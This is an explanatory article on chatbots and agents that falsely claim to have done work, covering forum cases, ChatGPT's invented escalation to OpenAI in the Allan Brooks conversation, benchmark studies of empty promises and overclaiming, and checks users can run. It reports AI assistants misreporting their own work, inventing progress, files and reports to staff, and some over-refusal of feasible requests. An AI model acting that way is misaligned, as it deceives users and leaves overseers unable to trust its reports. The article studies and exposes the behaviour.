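# When chatbots claim to have finished work they have not done

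## What a false claim of finished work is

A false completion claim is a statement by an AI assistant that it did some work or delivered something when it did not. The claim can be about a translation, an attached file, a refund, a reminder or a code review. Chatbots make such claims in ordinary conversation, as do more independent systems that carry out long jobs by operating other software. Most of the research on the subject dates from 2026, and most of it is in preprints, which are made public before peer review.

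In 2025 a Reddit user called Emotional_Stranger_5 spent 16 days working with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on an illustrated children's book, then asked a forum of ChatGPT users how to download the 700-page, 487 MB file they expected. According to PC Gamer's *'I have been fooled'*, ChatGPT had only claimed to be building the book, and there was nothing to download. The user had done real work, spending two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology for children who lived nearby, and wanted ChatGPT to improve the prose and draw the pictures. These details come from the user's own posts, the first of which the user later took down, according to ITC.ua's *The user believed that ChatGPT had written a 700-page, 500MB children’s book*.

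PC Gamer's reporter then tried something similar with *Moby-Dick*, uploading the text and asking for an illustrated edition. ChatGPT produced a sample page, downloadable as a PDF, with placeholder text where the pictures would go. When he asked for the whole book, ChatGPT asked him more about his preferences and said that "advanced PDF generation tools are temporarily unavailable". We can learn little from one trial about how often this happens, but it suggests why a reasonable person might go on believing ChatGPT for two weeks, since it delivered a real sample page before failing to deliver the book.

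### How an assistant acts, and when it stops

The language model inside a chatbot produces text. To save a file, send an email or set a reminder, it needs a tool, which is separate software that a developer has made available to it. A tool call is a structured request from the model that makes this software act. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own". If a model describes sending an email but no tool is used, the email is not sent.

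OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides tool calling into five steps. The application (the chatbot's surrounding software) sends the model the user's message and a list of the tools it may use. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the tool's code, then sends the result back to the model. The model then writes its reply to the user or makes another call.

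Suppose someone asks for a letter as a Word document. If all goes well, the model makes a tool call requesting a file with a certain name and contents, the application creates the file and returns a confirmation, and the model writes "I have saved the file." Because the application saves the file and the model only generates the sentence reporting it, the model could write the same sentence after skipping the tool call or receiving an error.

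An agent is a language model that works through a task by making tool calls in a loop, with each result feeding into the next request. A turn is everything the assistant does between a user's message and the end of its reply, including its use of tools. The transcript is the record, in order, of the messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. A turn can end because the job is finished, but Anthropic's documentation also lists a reply that reached its length limit, a refusal, and, for tools that run on Anthropic's servers, a pause after too many rounds with the work still incomplete.

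An ordinary chat assistant stops when its turn ends and does not run again until the user writes. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* reports that an editor at the technology news site asked ChatGPT to turn nine photographs of printed tables, about 250 entries in all, into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT agreed. An hour later he asked how much longer it would take, and it answered "About 2–3 hours". The next day there was still no spreadsheet, and ChatGPT told him that it could not keep working after a turn had ended. It also said that his question about the time had "paused the build", which cannot be right either if nothing was being built between turns.

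ChatGPT can, however, run one-time and recurring jobs at set times, according to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also lets developers start a long response in the background and check on it later. In both cases, software around the model keeps the work going or starts it again, so "I'm working on it" may be true in one product and impossible in another. ITC.ua reproduced a Reddit reply to the children's book author that offered a rule of thumb. If ChatGPT claims to be working in the background but the screen shows no progress bar or other indicator, the reply said, no work is going on.

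An assistant may also do work that it never mentions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. Each session can leave up to three records: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software keeps the log. On average, a report referred to about one logged action in eleven. This figure is rough because a language model matched about half of the claims to the log, and it credited the agents more readily than a human reader did. Most of the omissions are probably harmless, since few people want a list of every file an agent looked at. Still, whether a report mentions a step does not show whether the agent took it.

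### The kinds of false completion claim

Researchers have named several kinds of false completion claim. They differ mainly in what one has to look at to find the claim false.

An *empty commitment* is a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or software can carry out, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot without a scheduler. The term comes from *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which starts from an older theory of promising. In that theory, a commitment means that one party owes another an action, once some condition holds and within some period, unless something releases the first party. The commitment is empty if the agent has no way to bring about the action when the condition holds and within the period. Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. The agent may have no tool for the job ("I'll email you the summary",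 with no email tool), it may not be running when the time comes to act, or the job may need another person whom the agent cannot instruct ("A colleague will call you back"). They count "once you send the file, I'll review it" separately, because the user's next message will start the agent again.

If the chatbot does have a scheduler, the same sentence can be an *unanchored promise*, which is a promise the chatbot makes without calling the tool it could use to keep it. "I'll remind you at 9 am" is unanchored if the turn contains no call that creates a reminder. Tang and colleagues check only whether the turn contains a call to a suitable tool, not whether the call's contents match the promise, so a reminder for the wrong day would pass.

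A *false action claim* is a statement that a specific action has already been completed, such as "Reminder set", when no tool call performed it. It may be the worst of the three for the user, since a promise at least gives them something to wait for and ask about.

*False success* is an agent's report that a task succeeded when the state of the system shows that it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the database has no record of this. The agent may have made many tool calls, but its claim is judged by the state in which they left the database. The claim can also be a database entry. In AppWorld, one of the two collections of test tasks that Advani used, the agent finishes by writing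 "success" or "fail" into a database field, and separate programs check whether the required changes took place.

The other collection consists of customer-service conversations, and Advani had to classify the agents' closing messages. He searched the messages from failed tasks for phrases that claimed completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for phrases that admitted failure, such as "unable". A human check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The method could still count a truthful message as a false claim, because a task counts as failed if any part of the final state is wrong, and the message may accurately describe a step that went right.

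An *overclaim* is a final report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, apply the term whether or not the delivered work is correct. An agent that skips half of the files but writes that it read them all has overclaimed, even if it guessed well and produced a good review. The researchers call it an *omission* when an agent leaves a gap in its reading and does not mention it. They count both as misleading, though only the overclaim contains a false statement.

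These kinds overlap. "Your return request has been submitted" is a false action claim if the agent never called the returns tool. If it called the tool but the shop's database contains no return, the claim is a false success, and if the transcript shows that the tool gave an error, it is also an overclaim. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent transcripts for studying risky behaviour, includes an agent with read-only access to a document. The agent tries to edit the title, gets a permission error, and then tells the user that the title has been changed. The annotation guide usefully counts the attempt and the report as separate faults. Another example is a partial success, in which only three of five files upload but the agent reports five. A user who opened one or two of the uploaded files would have found nothing wrong.

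### What does not count

A false claim of finished work differs from a wrong fact about the world. If a chatbot gets the population of Peru wrong, a reader has to check a source outside the conversation to find out. Smyth and colleagues distinguish the two errors by the evidence used to judge them. Researchers judge a hallucination, the usual term for an invented fact, against the model's input or general knowledge, and an overclaim against the record of the agent's own tool calls, which the agent already had when it wrote its report.

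Poor work is not a false completion claim if the assistant did the work and described it accurately. For example, an assistant that translates a whole document into clumsy prose can truthfully say the translation is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can report accurately on an unfinished job or inaccurately on a successful one.

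One of their cases is close to this boundary. A developer's program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding all its database commands because each began with a comment. The agent had made a real edit, and if it had said only that it had added some code and not tested it, its report would have been honest even though the code was faulty. The report was false because it assured the developer of a result that the code did not produce.

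Yang and colleagues also separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records. For example, an agent may write that all the tests pass when it has not run them. If the tests do pass, the claim is true but unsupported, and a user who relies on it is relying on luck.

A *deferral* is a plain statement that the assistant cannot do what was asked, often with advice on how else to get it done, such as "I can't set reminders, but you could set an alarm on your phone." It is the right answer when the assistant lacks the tool it needs. Declining a request the assistant could have carried out is *over-refusal*. Tang and colleagues always report the over-refusal rate alongside the rate of failed promises, because an assistant that declined everything would make no false promises but would be useless.

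None of these definitions requires a finding about intent. To apply one, a person compares the model's claim with a record, which may be the list of available tools, the calls in a turn, the transcript or the state of a database. A user can establish that a file does not exist without deciding whether the model lied, which is a separate question that has more to do with how companies train their models.

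Checking a claim against the work requires a record of the work, and that record is sometimes inadequate. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and that the agent had then admitted or corrected. Even with transcripts, they could not establish the actual state of the work for 56 of these, about one in seven. Someone using an ordinary chatbot often has less evidence, perhaps only the conversation and whatever came with it.

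A user can check different things at different stages of a job. At the start, the assistant has only promised to deliver the work later. Later, the user can see whether a file or download link has appeared and, if the job was a translation, check whether all of the text is there. A long task ends with a report, which may be the only account of the work that anyone reads. A user with doubts may then ask the assistant or a second model whether the assistant did the work, and look into whether a tool was missing or broken. People tend to ask why models make false claims, and how to get truthful reports from them, only after they have caught a model making one.

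## Promises to deliver work later

Suppose a user uploads six documents, asks a chatbot to merge them into one report, and gets the reply, "I'll have it ready in an hour." For this to be true, software must keep the model running after the reply ends, or start it again. The model must also still have access to the documents, a tool that can make the report, and a way to deliver it. Users can tell almost nothing from the wording of the promise about whether these conditions are met.

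Three threads on OpenAI's community forum show how detailed such a promise can be. They are undated accounts by users, and people tend to post on forums when something has gone wrong, so the threads aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

In the forum thread *Chatgpt4 not providing deliverables*, the user reneeracciatti described uploading documents for ChatGPT to consolidate into a master report with training materials. ChatGPT said the work would take three to five days: one to two days for the spreadsheet, one for charts and a heat map, one to two for the training materials and half a day for a final review. It offered to adjust the timeline if the user needed the work sooner. Three days later nothing had arrived, and the user asked the forum whether to give it more time. Another member replied that the schedule was "a generated guess". The estimate was roughly what a human consultant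 might have quoted, which is probably why the user believed it.

In *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*, a user posted a long conversation with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The user wanted new branding on a picture of a food kiosk they were about to buy. ChatGPT estimated "a few hours to a day", then promised a draft in about an hour, then in one to two hours, and kept renewing the promise for about a day. When the user suggested that the system might be broken, ChatGPT replied that it was "actively working on the modifications". When the user asked to see its progress, it had none to show. When the user asked the time, it said that it had no built-in clock and, in the same reply, promised an update within two hours. Later the user wrote that the design must be done by now, and ChatGPT agreed that it was ready. It announced the upload several times before saying that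 it could not create or upload image files.

In the third case, according to *ChatGPT claims it can create a fusion 360 file*, a computer engineering student was discussing a vehicle's motor with ChatGPT when it offered, unprompted, to draw the vehicle in Fusion 360, a design program. Over about two days it gave hourly progress reports, then said the file was 150 MB and would not export properly. When pressed, it admitted it had never started.

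The schedule, the progress reports and the file size were all text that ChatGPT had generated, and they took no more work to produce than the original promise. But an assistant with the right software around it could truthfully send much the same messages. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the assistant can do after its reply ends.

### When a promise is empty

Tang and colleagues, whose preprint supplied the term "empty commitment", built a test around this point by writing or collecting 293 requests that invite the answer "I'll get back to you". Of these, 93 ask for a reminder or follow-up ("Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning"). The other 200 are split evenly among requests to watch for an event, have a person call back, deliver something later, and remember a fact for the next conversation. Each request follows a sentence or two of ordinary context, such as a remark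 that the user is working through some bills.

Tang and colleagues gave each model every request in five setups. In one, the model had no tools. In another, it had basic tools, including a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which would let it act later. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to a human team through tickets and escalations. All the tools were simulated, so no reminder reached anyone. In the main comparison, the model received a short description of its role and a list of its tools, but was not told whether it would ever run again. The researchers say companies usually set up their assistants this way.

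They call the three kinds of empty promise *temporal* failure (the assistant will not be running when the time comes), *capability* failure (it has no suitable tool or lasting memory) and *agentive* failure (it cannot instruct the person who is supposed to act). The same sentence can therefore be an empty promise in one setup and a sound one in another.

| The assistant writes | It lacks the means | It has the tool and calls it | It has the tool but does not call it |
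|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" | Empty (temporal) | Backed by a reminder | Unanchored |
| "Next time, I'll remember your preferences" | Empty (capability) | Backed by a saved note | Unanchored |
| "A colleague will call you back today" | Empty (agentive) | Backed by a ticket | Unanchored |
| "I'll email you the summary tomorrow" | Empty (capability) | No setup had email | No setup had email |

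A promise to deliver work later can fail for more than one reason. If ChatGPT's final admission is true, it could not deliver the kiosk design because it was not running between messages and could not have made the picture even if it had been. A scheduler would have fixed only the first problem.

The researchers used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to label the replies. It first picked out every promise of later action without being told which tools the assistant had. Fixed rules then compared each promise with the setup and with the tool calls in the same turn. Separately, GPT-6.1 Sol answered five yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether the reply made a false action claim. A reply failed if it contained a false action claim, an empty commitment or an unanchored promise.

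### How often models make such promises

The main experiment used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That is small by current standards, but a company might well choose one of them for a cheap customer-service bot.

With no tools, these models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Empty commitments made up 37.2 percentage points of this, and false action claims such as "Done! I've set a reminder" made up the other 8.7. The best of the four, Qwen3.5 9B, failed in 35.5% of replies and the worst, Ministral 3 14B, in 59.7%. The models were capable of saying no, but only 41.2% of all replies were deferrals.

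The next table gives the failure rate in each setup, pooled over the four models. It also gives the share of promises that were empty, which matters more to someone who has already received a promise. Both columns leave out promises that depend only on the user's next message.

| Setup | Replies that failed | Promises that were empty |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 100% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% | 100% |
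| Basic tools and scheduler | 14.8% | 34.8% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% | 65.4% |
| Basic tools and tickets | 23.7% | 56.0% |

The two 100% figures follow from the definition, since an assistant that cannot act later breaks every promise to act later, however few it makes. The figures for the other setups depend on the particular mix of requests. With a scheduler, the models almost stopped making temporal failures, but they still promised to send emails or remember things, which a scheduler does not help them do.

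Failure rates also varied widely with the kind of request. Without tools, the models failed on 82% of requests to remember something and 19% of requests to watch for an event. These two figures include replies written in the role of a customer-support agent. Requests to deliver something later are the closest to our example of a report promised in an hour. The models failed on 47% of these without tools and 4% when they had a scheduler.

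Even with a scheduler available, the models failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises they could have kept by using it. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked for missing information, such as the time of a reminder. In the memory setup, the models falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4% of replies, so a user who checked only whether the assistant had a memory could still have been misled.

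Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate without tools, but when it had a scheduler, it declined 15.0% of the requests it could have carried out. Llama 3.1 8B, which failed in half of its replies without tools, declined only 0.5%. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that an assistant can't do the task, although it does at least keep the user from waiting.

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol. Without tools it failed in 4.4% of replies, and it made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across all setups. It mostly deferred. With a scheduler it often asked a question before acting, and it made no tool call for 1.2% of the promises it could have kept. This suggests that leading models now make far fewer promises of this kind than small ones do. But GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, and it ran with different settings from the other models, including some reasoning before each answer.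 The difference is large enough for its direction to be believable, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

To check the judge, two people labelled 300 replies from the four smaller models without seeing its verdicts. Both labelled 100 of these replies, and they agreed almost perfectly. The automatic labels matched theirs in 77% of cases. The method caught 92% of the replies that the annotators considered failures, but they considered only 69% of the replies it flagged to be failures. Its typical mistake was to count a deferral or a clarifying question as an empty promise.

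If we remove false alarms at that rate and add nothing back for missed failures, the 45.9% falls to 31.5%, which the researchers give as a lower bound. They appear to have applied a correction from a sample across all five setups to the setup without tools, which would make the bound itself an estimate. Even so, nearly a third of replies is a high failure rate. The paper also tests three remedies, such as telling the model when it will run.

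The rate was very different in real conversations from 2023 and 2024. Tang and colleagues also examined about 49,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These assistants had no tools, so any promise of later action was empty. The automatic method found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 assistant turns. When people checked 49 of the detected cases, they confirmed only 7, which lowers the estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000. Most of the false alarms were promises in text the user had requested, such as a character's line in a story or a sentence in a draft email.

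Most of the gap arises because every request in the benchmark asks for action later, while hardly any WildChat users asked for that. The researchers had hoped to take some of their 293 requests from WildChat and another chat log, but no candidate passed their review. If the older assistants had made empty promises as often as the small models did in the test, the rate of 0.39 per 1,000 turns would mean that about one turn in a thousand asked for later action. This is only an illustration, because the models differ and the number of cases the method missed in the logs is unknown.

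The researchers' choice of requests also raises the benchmark rate. They wrote 153 from templates, mainly to fill the categories of memory and later delivery, where promises turned out to be most common. Without tools, the templated requests failed 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from commands to voice assistants and 12.0% for those from customer support. Users who rarely ask an assistant to do something later will rarely get an empty promise, but the low rate in old logs is no reassurance to someone who has just been told "in an hour", because the benchmark tests that situation.

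### Assistants that can work after the reply

Some current products can keep such a promise, and they normally leave a record that the user can check. In ChatGPT, a user can ask in ordinary language for a reminder, a recurring report or a notice when something changes. If this creates a scheduled task, ChatGPT confirms it in the conversation, and a labelled task appears there, as OpenAI's help page illustrates. The task is also listed on a page called Scheduled, where the user can pause, edit or delete it. The confirmation sentence is weak evidence that the task exists, because the model could write the same sentence without scheduling anything. The entry on the Scheduled page is much better evidence, because the model cannot create one just by writing that it exists.

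OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, a guide for users, explains that the page also shows when a task will next run. Users can open the task to see its latest result and past runs. Willison (2026), a software developer, gives an example of a request that suits this sort of feature: check an online code repository once an hour until a new version of Python appears, "then tell me about it". A few years ago, no chatbot could have kept a promise to do this.

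The limits on ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can show that it could not deliver work as promised. Free accounts can have up to three active tasks, each running at most once a day at a broad time such as morning or afternoon. Hourly runs and exact times require a paid plan, so if ChatGPT tells someone on a free account that it will send a file at exactly 3 pm, it cannot have scheduled a task for that time.

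A real task can also fail to produce the work. A task created inside a ChatGPT project cannot open the files the user stored in that project, so it could not merge six documents kept there. A task may also pause because it needs the user's approval, has been inactive, or belongs to a chat the user archived or deleted. If it needs files on the user's computer, the computer must stay on with the desktop app running.

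OpenAI's product for a single long job is ChatGPT Work, an agent introduced in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can work on a project for hours while the user follows its progress, answers its questions and changes its direction. This is the company's description of its own product, not a measure of how often the work gets finished, but it means that an estimate of "about two hours" may be reasonable in Work. OpenAI advises people to choose Chat for questions and quick edits, and Work for tasks with several steps that should end in a result they can review. Someone who has been promised a report should first check whether they are using Chat or Work.

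Anthropic has similar features. It says that scheduled jobs in Cowork, the part of its Claude apps for longer tasks, run on remote computers and continue when the user's own machine is asleep. Past and upcoming runs appear under "Scheduled" in the sidebar. The desktop app for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has two kinds of scheduled task. Anthropic says a cloud task runs even when the computer is off, but a local task starts only if the app is open and the computer is awake. An assistant could therefore make a sound promise to run a local task overnight and then fail to keep it because the user closed the laptop.

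Smaller companies may give users less to look at. Marblism sells agents that it calls "AI Employees". Its help page *My AI Employees says "I'll get back to you"* (Musset) advises customers who get this reply to look for the "is typing" indicator. If it is absent, the agent is probably stuck, and the page recommends sending the request again with the word "now" added.

### How to judge "I'll have it ready in an hour"

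These details suggest a procedure that takes a few minutes and does not depend on the assistant's account of itself.

1. Work out what the promise requires. If it depends only on your next message, nothing has to run before then. "I'll have it ready in an hour" needs something to run in the meantime, as well as a tool that can make the thing you asked for.

2. Look for the job somewhere other than in the assistant's sentences. Depending on the product, this could be an entry on a Scheduled page, a task with a progress display, or an indicator that the agent is still active. A percentage or a list of completed stages typed into the chat does not count.

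3. If you find a job, open it. Check that it is active, that the instructions match what you asked for, and that it can reach the files it needs. For a scheduled task, look at the next run time as well. If all of this is in order, it is reasonable to wait, though the result will still need checking.

4. If you find nothing, ask for part of the work now, and make the part small enough to fit in one reply. For the merged report, you might ask for the first two pages. If the assistant produces them, carry on in pieces. If it gives you another delivery time, stop waiting and find a different way to get the work done.

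The last step partly worked for TechRadar's editor, whose spreadsheet had failed to arrive overnight. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT could transcribe the photographed tables one page at a time, producing separate files that he then loaded into Google Sheets himself. He got his data, but the process was more laborious than the one ChatGPT had offered.

People who follow this procedure will sometimes be too suspicious. A shop's chatbot may have passed a request to the staff through a system that customers cannot see, so they will find nothing at the second step even though the job is real. But asking for a small piece of work takes very little time, and the children's book author in the opening example lost 16 days by waiting.

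### Claims to have alerted someone

Chatbots sometimes promise that someone else will act. A statement like "I've reported this to our team" is harder to check than a promised file because the user may not expect to receive anything. Tang and colleagues found that such promises made up 1.3% of the later actions that the four small models promised as general assistants without tools, but 27.3% when the same models played a support agent for a utility company.

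A much more serious case involved Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In 2025 he spent about three weeks and 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. When he realised ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion, he tried to report it. ChatGPT told him it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later said "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and the conversation had been marked for human review.

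Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that none of this was true. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, studied the full conversation and published an analysis that October. He knew how these systems worked and did not think ChatGPT had any such ability. But its claims were so insistent that he began to doubt himself and asked OpenAI whether it had added it. The company confirmed that it had not.

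In the terms used here, ChatGPT's announcement that it would escalate the conversation was an empty commitment, and its statements that flags had been submitted were false action claims. According to Futurism, Brooks asked for proof, and ChatGPT answered that the conversation had automatically set off a critical alert inside the system. That answer was another false action claim.

OpenAI may well review some conversations, and Adler said that the company had automatic classifiers that could detect ChatGPT's excessive agreement with Brooks. He thought the problem was that their signals were not connected to the rest of the company's safety process. Such monitoring would run separately from what ChatGPT writes. A conversation might reach a reviewer without ChatGPT mentioning it, and ChatGPT's statement that a reviewer had been told was no evidence that this had happened.

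Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, but Adler found that most of the replies were generic or misdirected, including advice about personalisation settings, and that staff did not pass the case to the team responsible for user safety. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Brooks later sued the company, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which presents the plaintiffs' side of the case.

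Some support assistants can alert people. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a ticketing tool, the support agent backed 23.9% of its replies with a ticket or an escalation. A customer who is told that a ticket has been opened can ask for its number, but should check it with the company by phone, email or an account page, since a model can invent the number too. If the matter is urgent, or someone's safety depends on it, the user should contact the person or organisation directly and assume that the assistant's message was not sent.

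## Checking a file or download link

A chatbot may eventually send a message like "Your document is ready", with a link. The user can test the link, which they could not do with a promise. The message can still be wrong about whether the file exists, what it contains or where it is.

### How an assistant makes a file

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for developers who want their models to produce files, and the main steps are the same. Suppose the user has asked for a Word document.

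1. The model makes a tool call containing code. It does not produce the document directly, but writes a short program that will build it.
2. A sandbox runs the code. This is a closed-off computer, also called a container, and the program saves the document on its disk.
3. The tool returns a result to the model. In Anthropic's system, this includes any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded.
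4. The chat software turns the saved file into a link. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model's next message carries the file's name and ID as an annotation, which the developer's software can use to build a download link.
5. The storage expires. An OpenAI container expires after 20 minutes without use, and nobody can recover its files afterwards. Anthropic's containers last 30 days.

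These time limits apply to products that other developers build. ChatGPT also saves many files to a separate storage area called Library, and the Claude app keeps files available for download throughout a conversation.

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes how the process can go wrong between the second and fourth steps. Each command gets an empty output folder, and the system passes on only the files that the command leaves at the top level of that folder. A file saved anywhere else stays in the sandbox. Claude does not see which files the system passed on, so it could create a report and wrongly tell the user it was attached. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude copy the file into the folder and list the folder's contents in the same command, so that Claude can see whether the file is there.

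### What failure looks like

If the model made no tool call, there is no new file, and the link is only text the model typed, which may not respond to a click. A working link can also begin as typed text. In *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a member explained that the software looks for a link written in the expected form and matches it to a file in the container. Another developer had asked for a list of the container's files and received an empty one.

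In *M365 Copilot-created file placed at unreachable URL* (2025), a user reported that Microsoft's assistant claimed to have made a PowerPoint presentation and gave an address beginning "sandbox:/mnt/data", which the user could not click on. Such an address refers to a folder inside the assistant's sandbox, not a place on the web, so it does not show whether the presentation existed.

If the code failed, the record should contain an error message. A model can correct its code and run it again after an error, so the last attempt to save the file matters most. If that attempt failed, telling the user that the document is finished is an overclaim.

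Sometimes a file arrives but is not what the user asked for. *When “Generate the Final Deliverable” Produces Placeholder Output Instead* is an account by a user who supplied an existing proposal and a logo and wanted a 15-page version to send to a client. The assistant repeatedly presented outlines, placeholder PDFs and barely formatted text as the "final" document. An old version of a file can be harder to spot, since it may look finished and lack only the latest changes.

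The assistant may also claim to have uploaded the file to a file-sharing site. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that the Python environment ChatGPT uses for analysis cannot make outside web requests, so code running there cannot have uploaded the file. Some assistants can, however, save files through connected apps. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* says that Work can create a Google Doc if the user has connected a Google account. Claude can also save files to Google Drive. In either case, the user can look for the file in their own Google account.

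### Telling an expired file from one that never existed

A download link can also fail when the file is real, and the error message may not give the reason. In *Downloads are not working for files created by chatGPT*, a user got a "file expired" error within seconds of ChatGPT generating a simple spreadsheet. Switching to another model seemed to fix the problem. Another user, in *Links Created by ChatGPT Do Not Work*, checked the sandbox's folder and found it empty, but could not tell whether the file had never been saved there or the system had deleted it immediately.

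A download can fail because the whole service is having problems. In March 2026, ChatGPT users had trouble downloading files for 47.1 hours, according to *Increased errors with ChatGPT file downloads* (2026), a record kept by the outage tracker IsDown. OpenAI's status page also recorded a problem in *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations with files* (2026), which it marked as resolved on 5 August. A user who tried to download a real file during an outage could easily have concluded that ChatGPT had never created it.

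A user can check whether the file existed by looking first for the code that saved it and any error that followed, then for a stored copy. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* recommends opening Library when a file won't download from the chat, and filtering by "Generated". Some paid accounts have a page called Space instead. A file that appears in either place exists and may download from there.

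A file that isn't in ChatGPT's Library may still have been created. ChatGPT does not save files from temporary chats to Library, and it hides files that belong to locked chats. The user's storage may also be full, or they may be signed in to a different account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that in Enterprise workspaces, some files outside Library can expire after 48 hours.

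A small test can help. In *Incorrectly Claims to Generate Physical Documents*, a forum member suggested starting a new chat and asking for a one-page summary of the Harry Potter story as a Word document. The result, together with the record of the original job, suggests what happened:

| | The test file downloads | The test file fails too |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows that code saved the original | The original probably expired, or its link is broken | The service is probably at fault, so try again later |
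| You can see the record, and it shows no save | The assistant probably never made the original | It probably never made the original, and there may be a service fault or a disabled feature as well |
| You cannot see the record | The original may have expired or never existed | The test cannot settle it |

These explanations are likely but not proven. For instance, a large file can fail when a small one works. It is often quicker to ask the assistant to make the file again. In *Issue with PDF Download Link in ChatGPT*, regenerating 12 invoices and putting them in a new ZIP file solved the problem. A successful second attempt does not show that the first file existed, and the new file's contents may differ, so they need checking.

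### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

If the product displays a record of the chatbot's actions, that record is the easiest thing to check. UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a university guide, directs readers to a "View Analysis" link at the end of a reply, which opens the Python code ChatGPT used. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says users can review the actions Claude took in its sandbox.

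| Check | A good sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a tool call | Code saved a file with the right name, and no error followed | The file may be empty or unfinished, and some products hide the record |
| Download the file | A file arrives | Its contents may be wrong, and a failed download may be the service's fault |
| Open it | It opens in the right program and contains your material | Later pages may be placeholders |
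| Compare its size and page count with your request | Both are plausible for the work you ordered | Pictures increase the size, while large type and repeated text fill pages |
| Read the last page | The document reaches its planned end | Material may be missing from the middle |
| Check the modification time | It is later than your last request for changes | Code can set any time, and your computer may show only when you downloaded the file |

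A file's stated size can sometimes reveal a false claim before anyone tries to download the file. The Claude app limits files to 30 MB each, so if Claude offered someone a 487 MB book like the one in the opening example, they could not download it from the app as a single file.

### An example: a ten-page Word document

The user who started *Incorrectly Claims to Generate Physical Documents* gave ChatGPT an outline and asked for a ten-page film treatment (a prose account of a film's story). ChatGPT said it would deliver a Word document within an hour, but it didn't. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose the user asks again and immediately gets the reply "I've created your 10-page treatment", with a link to treatment.docx.

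The user opens the record and finds code that saves treatment.docx, with no error after it. The file downloads and opens in Word, with the film's title on the first page. It has the ten pages the user ordered but only 1,400 words, while ten pages of single-spaced prose would usually contain several thousand. The user scrolls down and sees that the word count is low because each scene starts on a new page and has only a few lines of text.

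The last page contains the film's ending, so someone who checked only the page count and the last page would have accepted the document. The user compares the headings with the outline and finds that four of the outline's 14 scenes, six to nine, are missing from the treatment. This comparison takes a few minutes for a ten-page document. A translation needs a more careful method, which the next section covers.

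The user names the four missing scenes and asks for a full page on each. ChatGPT supplies a second link. The browser may save the new file as "treatment (1).docx" beside the first, and the user could easily open the wrong one. The modification time can help, but searching the document for something from scene seven is a better test, because the first version lacked that scene.

### The risk of following an invented address

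Models also invent ordinary web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a preprint by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), tested 10 models and agents that had supplied links as evidence for their answers. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and concluded that the page had once existed if the archive had a copy. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy, and the researchers judged that these pages had probably never existed.

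They call these rates conservative, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved would count as invented. The 10 systems are also older than today's leading models. The study concerned citations, not downloads, and the archive test will not help with a private download link because the archive would not normally have a copy of the file.

Rates of dead links fell sharply when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links. GPT-5.1's rate dropped from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

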